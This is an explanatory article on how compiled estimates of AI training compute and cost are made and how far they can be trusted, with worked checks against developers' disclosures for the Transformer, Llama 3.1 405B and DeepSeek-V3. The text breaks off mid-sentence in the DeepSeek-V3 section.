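# How reliable are compiled estimates of AI training compute and cost?

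## What are the compilations of AI training compute and cost, and who uses them?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. People who follow AI use it as a rough measure of a model's scale, partly because it lets them compare models as different as a 2012 image classifier and a 2024 chatbot. Developers now publish little about the training compute of their leading models, and they seldom publish costs. Most figures in circulation therefore come from compilations, which are datasets of figures that someone other than the developer has gathered or estimated. The main one is the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

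### What a figure covers

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Analysts estimate the compute for a model of this type by multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six. Here that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure after rounding.

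The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. It leaves out the several rounds of post-training in which Meta taught the model to follow instructions. Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces the released model. Before and around that run, companies also use compute for experiments, failed attempts, synthetic data and models they never release. R&D compute includes all of this as well as the final training runs.

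Developing a model takes much more compute than its final training run alone. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total development, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Compiled figures for single models nearly always cover only the final run, so a reader who takes one as the full cost of developing a model could easily underestimate that cost by a factor of ten.

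### From 15 systems to 3,731

The best-known early series came from an AI developer, OpenAI. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later papers cite as *AI and Compute*, estimated the training compute of 15 systems, from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. Amodei and Hernandez chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to support an estimate. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and they confirmed most of the numbers with the researchers who had built the systems. They found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

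In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 "milestone" systems, the earliest from the 1950s, drawing partly on three other collections. They estimated a doubling time of about six months from 2010 onwards, much longer than OpenAI's estimate. They attributed the difference to the small samples in earlier work and its assumption of a single trend, where they saw separate trends for ordinary and very large models. So the choice of models affected the estimated doubling time, separately from any errors in the individual figures.

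That dataset became Epoch AI's database, which now has 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's guide to its fields. Only 1,429 of them (38%) have a figure for training compute. The cost estimates attract a lot of attention, but only 225 models (6%) have one.

Most published charts use one of three subsets. Each of the 1,128 notable models advanced the state of the art, collected many citations, reached over a million monthly users, cost a great deal to train or was historically important. Frontier models were among the largest by training compute at release, so the threshold rises over time. Large-scale models took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use.

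Epoch AI finds candidates through literature reviews, conference proceedings, benchmark results, news coverage, a weekly automated web search and suggestions from outsiders. Its inclusion rules leave a good deal to judgement. To count as state of the art, for instance, a model normally has to lead on a recognised benchmark (a standard test with 100 citations or submissions from several research groups), but staff may accept other convincing evidence. When a model comes in many sizes, they prefer the version that used the most compute. Coverage is densest for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, with only 215 entries from that earlier period as of June 2026. The result is a curated record of prominent models that tilts towards big ones, not a random sample of what developers have built.

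### One figure's route to the news

Epoch AI updates the database daily, and anyone may download it and reuse it with credit, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) took its methods from the notable-models data, and BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for investors, charted the compute figures against the price of information technology. Our World in Data republishes the figures as interactive charts, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) bases much of the research chapter of its annual AI Index on them.

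The figures for Llama 3.1 405B passed through most of this chain. Meta stated that training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a note that it calculated the number from the parameter count and dataset size. Epoch AI also estimated that the training cost $170 million at cloud rental prices, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) published that figure. The report calls it an estimate, credits Epoch AI beneath the chart, and warns that the report's compute figures exclude everything before the final run.

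Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had "measurably increased" their investment in their flagship models, with Meta's rise from $3 million to $170 million the largest. The article credits Stanford but doesn't mention Epoch AI, or that the $170 million is an outsider's estimate rather than a figure from Meta's accounts.

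The 2025 AI Index reproduces Epoch AI's projection, with an 80% confidence interval, that developers will have used up the available stock of public text between 2026 and 2032. The forecast also draws on Llama 3.1 405B, a named point on the chart, using a token count that again came from Meta. The chapter introduces a small error by calling Meta's summer 2024 flagship "Llama 3.3" in the text, though the charts have the right name.

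### Snapshots of a moving database

A republisher copies the data on a certain day, and the copy then stays as it is while Epoch AI goes on adding and revising. The 2025 AI Index used the database as it stood on 17 March 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used that of 12 February 2026, and a footnote cautions that yearly totals may not match the previous edition. They do not, as the charts of notable models by type of release show:

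| Year of release | Notable models, 2025 edition | Notable models, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

In the 2025 edition, releases fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024, and Stanford HAI suggested causes that included the growing size of training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. Eleven months later, the updated counts showed a fall of 18%. Much of the apparent slump had occurred because Epoch AI had not yet added the models or marked them as notable. The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 releases in 2024 to 95 in 2025. Since the count for 2024 had just changed by 37, a difference of three is very little evidence of what developers did in 2025.

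The row for 2018 is odder because its count fell from 51 to 37. Stanford HAI attributes the mismatch to Epoch AI continually adding new and historic models, but additions cannot lower a count. Some models must have lost their notable status or moved to another year. A stricter citation rule would remove models from the notable list, and the threshold is 1,000 citations on the Epoch AI data page but 5,000 on the Epoch AI inclusion page. This difference may explain the missing models, but that is a guess.

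The definition of a frontier model also varies. One version of the Epoch AI data page defines it as the top five by training compute at release and another as the top ten, while the guide to the database's fields says five. Two people who write "frontier models, according to Epoch AI" may therefore mean different sets. A figure is incomplete without the download date and the definition in force that day. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page is a good example because it gives the date it retrieved the data (most recently 26 November 2026) and keeps dated archive copies.

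### When a comparison counts as a check

Readers can test a compiled figure by comparing it with a primary disclosure, which is a figure that the developer or company published itself. The comparison is useful only if the two figures cover the same scope, use the same units and were derived independently.

Scope is easy to mistake because figures that cover different things can have similar labels. OpenAI's $5 billion and $500 million are both "compute spending" for 2024, but they differ in scope and don't conflict. The mismatch is milder in Epoch AI's entry for Llama 3.1 405B, where the training compute field is defined as pre-training plus fine-tuning but the value, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches Meta's total for pre-training alone. A developer's figure that included post-training would have a slightly broader scope, and the gap could be wide for a model with heavy post-training.

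Differences in units also cause errors. FLOP is a number of operations and FLOP per second is a speed, but even careful publications confuse them. A footnote in the 2025 AI Index defines the petaFLOP as 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the charts use it for totals. OpenAI's 2018 series is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, so comparing their figures without converting them introduces a factor-of-two error. Dollar figures need the same care, because the AI Index adjusts its costs for inflation and a company's statement from the time will not.

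People most often overlook the condition of independence. When a developer's paper reports training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in the database, so the entry necessarily agrees with the paper. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is hardly more independent. Epoch AI did the multiplication itself but used Meta's parameter and token counts, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not whether Meta really trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

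A shared source can be harder to spot. The 2025 AI Index puts the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, at 470 petaFLOP, the same figure that OpenAI got by counting operations in 2018. The number was probably copied from one compilation to the next rather than calculated independently, because the inputs that OpenAI printed multiply out to 486, and a new calculation from them would be very unlikely to give 470.

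Our World in Data colours each model by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it. This separates out most of the figures copied directly from developers, but some of the estimates still rely on developers' data. An entry that Epoch AI calculated from a developer's own parameter and token counts appears as "estimated" unless "reported" is also among its listed methods.

Some estimates can be partly checked. In its database notes, Epoch AI calculates the training compute of Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, in two ways. The parameter and token counts give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 1.72 million hours that Meta's chips ran, at an assumed 40% of their rated speed, give 7.7 × 10²³. Both calculations rely on Meta's disclosures but use different figures, so a false token count would probably have made the results disagree. Comparing them is therefore a fair test of whether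 Meta's disclosures are consistent with one another, and they agree to within 9%.

For some secretive developers, Epoch AI infers a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI tells users to drop those entries from any study of how test scores depend on compute, because the compute figures were derived from the scores.

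## How is training compute estimated when the developer gives no figure?

When a developer doesn't report a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from what the developer did disclose. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's database documentation, describes three methods. Operation counting needs the model's size and the amount of training data, while the hardware-time method needs the type and number of chips and how long they ran. Benchmark imputation needs only the model's test scores, so it's the fallback for developers that disclose almost nothing. Epoch AI prefers operation counting when it has a choice, because the hardware-time method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips worked.

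### Operation counting

During training, a language model predicts the next token and then adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The prediction step is called the forward pass. In a typical layer, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the layer adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

The training software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers, which engineers call the backward pass. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token. Together the two passes cost 6 FLOP, which explains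 the six in the formula already applied to Llama 3.1 405B:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out some smaller groups of operations, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because the software does it only once per batch of data and a batch can be very large (4 million tokens for Llama 2 70B). A larger omission is the part of the attention step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons don't involve parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's operation counts for each type of layer imply that the comparisons add about a sixth to the total for a standard model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers and trains on texts of 8,000 tokens.

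The formula also fails for networks that reuse their parameters. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same few parameters at many positions in an image, so it performs far more than 2 FLOP per parameter. For these designs, Epoch AI counts connections instead of parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models need the opposite correction. They contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token through only a few of them, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, according to a collection of Epoch AI's posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Each trillion tokens of training therefore takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10²⁴, which is 31 times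 too high.

The number of training tokens is hard to determine because developers often train on the same data more than once, and the formula counts every token the model processed, including repeats. Epoch AI's database has a field for dataset size, but the *Epoch Database Guide*, an early 2024 version of the documentation, defined it as the number of distinct items and measured language data in words instead of tokens. Multiplying that field by six times the parameters would have given too low an estimate for a model that made several passes over its data. Epoch AI now records the number of passes for 809 models, about 22% of the total. For the others, an analyst has to find the number elsewhere or assume a value, and assuming one pass when there were four makes the estimate a quarter of the true value.

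Developers can also be vague about the size of the dataset. Epoch AI mentions announcements that give only "trillions" of data points, which could mean 2 trillion tokens or 20 trillion. The result of operation counting can then be off by a factor of ten, even though the arithmetic is precise.

### The hardware-time method

An analyst who doesn't know the size of the dataset may still know something about the computers. The formula is then:

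training compute ≈ chips × training time × rated speed × utilization

A chip's rated speed is the maximum number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images pixel by pixel. OpenAI disclosed that one large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip, or one day by 2,500 of them. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the V100's rated speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

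2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization, the same chips and days give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.7 times the estimate at 30%. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large training runs, so either rate would have been defensible without further information. It chose 30% because the V100 reaches its top speed only when the network's dimensions suit the chip's specialised circuits.

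Published utilization figures vary more widely than the typical range. Epoch AI collected figures from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, both large language models. An analyst who assumed 40% for both would overestimate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 1.6 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.4. Errors of this size aren't large for this field, but they affect most hardware-time estimates, because the database has the preferred measure of utilization for only 63 models. That measure counts only the calculations that contributed to the trained model. Another 25 entries have a measure that counts all the calculations the chips did, and an analyst who treats the two as the same will estimate too much compute.

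Researchers who need a utilization rate for many models tend to assume the same rate for all of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used 40% to calculate how large a machine each leading training run needed. Epoch AI found weak evidence that utilization was rising among frontier models, but left the trend out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the effect was small.

Estimates based on reported training hours will also be too high if those hours include restarts, debugging and warm-up, but the analyst uses a utilization figure from a period when training ran smoothly. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the carbon emissions from training thousands of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To allow for restarts, debugging and warm-up, it multiplied the ideal training time by an extra factor.

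A wrong assumption about the number format, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each value, can cause a much larger error than any plausible mistake about utilization. Chips work much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so the analyst must know the format to pick the right speed from the datasheet. In Epoch AI's averages for chips in papers from 2018, the 16-bit speed was about 12 times the 32-bit speed, and for 2021 it was about 6 times. OpenAI didn't state the format for ImageGPT. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit because a large company had trained the model in 2020 and had good reason to use the faster option. If OpenAI used 32-bit numbers, the estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP would be several times too high.

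When a paper doesn't state the number format used in training, Epoch AI's guide offers rules of thumb. Models from before 2019 probably used 32-bit numbers, and large corporate models since then probably used the fastest format available. For academic work, Epoch looks at the software's default settings, because the few PhD students it asked seemed to leave them unchanged. If the paper doesn't name the chip either, the guide recommends using the average speed of chips in other papers from that year, taken from a table based on 35 publications.

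Because the notable-models data did not then include number formats, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* rated each machine by its highest speed in any of three formats (32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit). Epoch AI now uses a language model to classify the formats and measured a 4% error rate on a validation set of 192 models. This error rate is low, but a wrong label can change a hardware-time estimate by a factor of six or more.

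When a developer discloses enough, an analyst can use both formulas and compare the results. Epoch AI did this for a few models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. This supports the formulas, but it is weaker evidence about estimates for models with sparse disclosures, because the comparison requires the inputs to both formulas.

### Post-training

The two formulas can also give different estimates for the same model, even when both calculations are sound, because they may cover different stages of training. Operation counting usually starts from the size of the pre-training dataset, so it leaves out post-training unless the analyst adds it separately. The training-time field in Epoch AI's database is meant to include every phase, so a hardware-time estimate based on it would include post-training.

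Post-training compute is hard to estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on that token takes about another 6. An analyst would therefore need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of them the developer used for training, but developers seldom give either number. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, a figure for pre-training alone would be half the true total.

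Epoch AI's documentation is unclear about where fine-tuning compute belongs. The database's training compute field is meant to include it, but the *Estimation* page puts it in a separate column, which has a value for only 260 models.

### Benchmark imputation

When a developer discloses neither the size of the model nor the hardware, Epoch AI tries to infer the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. It collects scores for models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve of score against compute. The curve starts near the score for random guessing, rises with compute and flattens near the maximum score. Epoch AI finds the new model's score on each curve, reads off the corresponding compute and takes the median across all the benchmarks.

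Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so the estimate depends on which reference models are used. For leading language models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Less efficient reference models would have made the estimates too high.

Independent evidence supports the shape of the curves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best score a model can attain after post-training follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of pre-training compute. The relationship was fairly stable over time for four of the six tasks. But many models score below the best attainable for their compute. Imputation also estimates compute from score, which is harder than predicting score from compute, because near the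 flat top of a curve a tiny difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in compute.

Even on the steep part, a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a developer who gained 6 points through better data would appear to have used about three times as much compute. Taking the median over several benchmarks reduces the effect of one odd score, but it can't correct for a model that does better on all of them than its compute would suggest.

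Epoch AI tested the method by cross-validation. It removed a model with known compute from the reference set, estimated its compute from the scores and compared the answer with the known figure. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once. Epoch AI published these results:

| Removed from the reference set | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
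| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: small model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: medium model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: large model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Across all the data points, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates in the table are too high, but seven is too few to establish a bias. The estimate for the large Llama model rose from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Epoch AI also removed the two smaller models in its family from the reference set, so the estimate depends a good deal on which other models are in the set.

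These tests used models with known compute, but the method is for models without it, which is the main reason for caution. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) treats families of models as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. If secretive developers are more efficient than open ones, imputation will overestimate their compute, and cross-validation on open models won't reveal the error. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected AI systems and found a compute figure for all 35 whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones, so every system without a figure was closed. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because they result from developers' disclosure policies.

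Epoch AI didn't impute training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation when answering a question and so can score higher without more training. It also excluded Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models with imputed figures and had probably benefited from more efficient training. For these excluded models, Epoch AI gives no compute figure and judges only that the total probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

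Epoch AI advises leaving imputed figures out of studies like Denain's. An imputed model lies close to the fitted curve because Epoch AI used the curve to place it there, so adding many such models to a chart would make the relationship look tighter than it is and hide differences in efficiency that a researcher might want to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one capability scale without assuming any relationship with compute, but comparing that scale with imputed compute would still be circular. The database has a field for the estimation method, so researchers can remove imputed entries with one filter.

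Epoch AI also uses less precise clues. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it estimated the compute from the known cost of training and a cloud provider's chip prices. The startup Inflection announced that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10²⁵, the figure Inflection had reported for the model's weaker predecessor, reasoning that the newer model must have used at least as much. This adjustment is sensible, but the accuracy of any figure based on the 40% clue depends on the GPT-4 estimate.

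### What the confidence labels mean

Since the methods differ so much in reliability, Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to most entries. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval, meaning that the true value should lie inside the range nine times out of ten. An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would have these ranges:

| Label | Margin either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
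| Confident | 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | about 31 times | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

The top of the range is nine times the bottom for a Confident entry and about a thousand times the bottom for a Speculative one.

Staff label each entry according to which inputs they had to assume. An entry is Confident if the developer reported the values or if they follow from reported details without assumptions. It is usually still Confident if utilization is the only guess, because utilization typically falls within a narrow range. MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one V100, is Likely because the missing information about number format and specialised circuits could change the result by a factor of four. An entry is normally Speculative if the training time and hardware are guesses, as with GPT-4.

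One label covers the training compute, the parameter count and the dataset size, and it reflects the least certain of them. A Speculative entry may therefore contain an exact parameter count, or even a good compute figure if the developer reported the compute but the dataset size had to be guessed. A researcher who keeps only Confident entries will exclude that figure. Empty fields don't count towards the label, so a model can be labelled Confident because of its parameter count even when the database has no compute figure for it.

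The margins are also the same in both directions, even though some errors go in only one. Leaving out post-training or repeated data makes an estimate too low, and counting the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model makes it too high.

Epoch AI doesn't describe the labels consistently. In its public FAQ, it describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x" but doesn't mention that one in ten should fall outside that range. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it uses different labels (High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative) and places GPT-4 under Low-precision, even though its documentation uses GPT-4 as the example of a Speculative estimate.

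### Has anyone tested the 90% ranges?

Epoch AI used the labels before it gave them numerical ranges. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, Confident meant that staff had made no significant assumptions, Likely meant that they had made some but had most of the key information, and Speculative meant that the estimate rested on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI switched to 90% intervals on 19 June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, which does not mention any review of the labels staff had already assigned.

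Ranges given as 90% ranges are calibrated if about 90% of them contain the true value. To test this, someone could compare Epoch AI's estimates with figures that developers disclosed later and count how many fell within the range. Neither Epoch AI nor anyone else appears to have published such a test. In its documentation overview, Epoch AI promises an account of how it audits accuracy, but *Database updates*, the page on recurring processes, covers only new models, citation counts and data files. In the older guide, Epoch AI asked reviewers to check whether a value looked reasonable beside similar models, and called for periodic spot checks. Such checks catch typing errors and misplaced zeros, but they are less likely to catch a mistaken assumption that affects all the similar models too.

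Partial evidence suggests the ranges are wide enough for well-documented models. The two formulas agreed to within a factor of 1.7 where Epoch AI compared them, well inside the margin for Confident entries. In cross-validation, the 90% range of errors from benchmark imputation reached a factor of 5, which would fit within the margin for Likely entries. Neither result tests the labels on closed models, where the estimates are weakest.

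A proper test would need a fair number of disclosures. If the ranges were perfectly calibrated, ten out of ten true values would fall inside them 35% of the time, so a perfect score on ten models would not show whether the ranges were about right or much too wide. The tester would also need old copies of the database, because Epoch AI replaces an estimate when a better figure becomes available. Our World in Data's dated archives could supply some of them. A harder problem is that developers who eventually disclose their compute may differ from those who never do, so a good result for the first group wouldn't necessarily apply to the second.

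## How close do estimates come when the developer does publish?

Some developers have disclosed enough about a model for outsiders to redo the estimate and compare results. The Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, is a useful first case because Epoch AI's documentation uses it as the worked example of counting operations.

### The Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the Google paper that introduced the Transformer, puts the training compute of its larger translation model at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its worked example, less than a third as much.

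The paper's figure looks like the true value, but it is an estimate too. Vaswani and colleagues used the hardware-time method, with eight Nvidia P100 chips running for 3.5 days (302,400 seconds) at 9.5 trillion FLOP per second:

8 × 302,400 × 9.5 × 10¹² = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

They describe 9.5 trillion FLOP per second as an estimate of the speed that a P100 can sustain with 32-bit numbers, but it is roughly the chip's maximum. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists a peak of 19 trillion for the P100, which is its 16-bit speed, and the chip runs half as fast with 32-bit numbers. The 9.5 trillion figure therefore assumes about 100% utilization. At the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical, the same chips and days give between 6.9 × 10¹⁸ and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the low end almost exactly matches Epoch AI's count.

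That match is partly luck, because Epoch AI's count uses two wrong inputs. The larger Transformer represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, and each attention layer begins by multiplying the whole list by several sets of parameters. Epoch AI's calculation uses an input of 64 numbers, which is the width of one of the 16 "heads" that work in parallel inside the layer. It also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, while the paper gives about 37,000 for English and German. With both inputs corrected, Epoch AI's formulas give 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 39% more than the published example. That implies a utilization of 42%, near the middle of the typical range.

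Epoch AI also counts the model's parameters in its documentation, gets about 210 million and notes that this matches the paper's 213 million. That calculation contains the same mistake, but a second mistake roughly cancels it out. A language model has a table of embeddings, which turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns such lists back into predictions. Vaswani and colleagues used one set of parameters for the source language, the target language and the output layer, but Epoch AI counted three separate sets.

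| Part of the model | Epoch AI's inputs | The paper's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 22 million | 75 million |
| Fully connected layers | 101 million | 101 million |
| Embeddings and output layer | 92 million | 38 million |
| Total parameters | 215 million | 214 million |

Epoch AI left out 53 million attention parameters and added 54 million embedding parameters that don't exist, so the parameter total came out right. The errors don't cancel in the compute estimate, because the missing attention parameters lower the FLOP count, while the extra embeddings add nothing to it, since looking up an embedding takes no arithmetic. An analyst who relied on the matching parameter total would have had no reason to suspect the compute figure.

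Google later measured how fast the chips ran. Patterson and colleagues report 6.7 trillion FLOP per second on each P100, which is about 70% of the 32-bit maximum and well above the typical range. They report a total of 1.61 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original paper's figure is 1.4 times this total. The corrected operation count is too low by a factor of 1.7, and Epoch AI's published example is too low by a factor of 2.3.

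Some of the remaining gap may come from padding. The chips process sentences in batches, and the software fills out the shorter ones with blank positions that take computing time but don't appear in the token count. A measurement of everything the chips computed would include that work, but operation counting leaves it out.

The choice of reference figure can affect the result of any test of Epoch AI's confidence labels. The published example is within a factor of three of Google's measurement, as the Confident label requires, but the figure in the original paper is 3.3 times as high as the example, which puts it narrowly outside that margin.

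### Developers' figures are often calculations

Developers that publish training compute still tend to calculate it instead of measuring it, and their methods differ. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't explain how Meta calculated its figure for Llama 3.1 405B, but the standard formula gives the same result, so Meta probably used it. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a large open multilingual model, calculated with a short Python script that counts all the major operations, including the attention comparisons that the standard formula omits.

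These calculations can also be wrong. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on tables of data, first estimated FLOP with a software tool that left out some of the attention operations. The researchers noticed the omission, wrote their own formula and recalculated the affected runs. If they had published the original figures, any compilation that copied them would have repeated the error.

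### Llama 3.1

Meta's disclosures for Llama 3.1 405B allow a better check, because they include the computing time as well as the parameters and tokens. Meta's model card, which Microsoft reproduces in its model catalogue, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have done

30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

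Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is 35% of that, a plausible utilization but lower than the 38% to 43% Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

Two things explain most of the difference. First, the hours appear to include time when the chips weren't training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and says only that more than 90% of the time was spent on useful training. For the main stage on 16,384 chips, Meta reports 41% utilization while training was running. If the chips were training 90% of the time, average utilization over all the hours would be about 37%.

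Second, Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out the attention comparisons. Nvidia's count for this model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10¹² per token, while the standard formula gives 2.43 × 10¹². Nvidia's count brings the total for 15.6 trillion tokens to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 9% more than Meta reported, and raises the implied utilization to 38%, close to the expected 37%.

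It is unclear whether the 15.6 trillion total includes the roughly 800 billion tokens Meta used towards the end of pre-training to teach the model to handle longer texts. If it doesn't, those tokens add at least another 5% to the compute.

An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above Meta's figure. This is a good result for the hardware-time method, but the same assumption is much less accurate for the smaller models on the same model card. Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models on about 15 trillion tokens each, so operation counting gives 7.2 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their 1.46 million and 7.0 million chip-hours imply utilizations of only 14% and 25%. Assuming 40% would make the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model almost three times too high.

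The low percentages don't necessarily mean that Meta trained these models inefficiently. The model card gives the total hours needed to train each model, while the token counts cover only pre-training. If post-training and other work took up a larger share of the hours for the small models, their utilization would look lower than it was. Either way, an outsider with only the hours could not have known that 40% utilization suited one model in the family and not another.

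Secondary reports can introduce errors even when the developer's figures are clear. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million chip-hours, 16.55 trillion tokens and over 54 days of pre-training. The 39.3 million chip-hours are Meta's total for all three models, 27% more than the 30.84 million used for the 405B model. The 16.55 trillion tokens come from a formula Meta used to plan the run, and the real number was 15.6 trillion. The 54 days were the period in which Meta recorded interruptions. On 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 78 days. An analyst relying on the report who multiplied 16,384 chips by 54 days would underestimate the chip-hours by nearly a third.

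### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model trained largely with 8-bit numbers. Both features make the estimate harder. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

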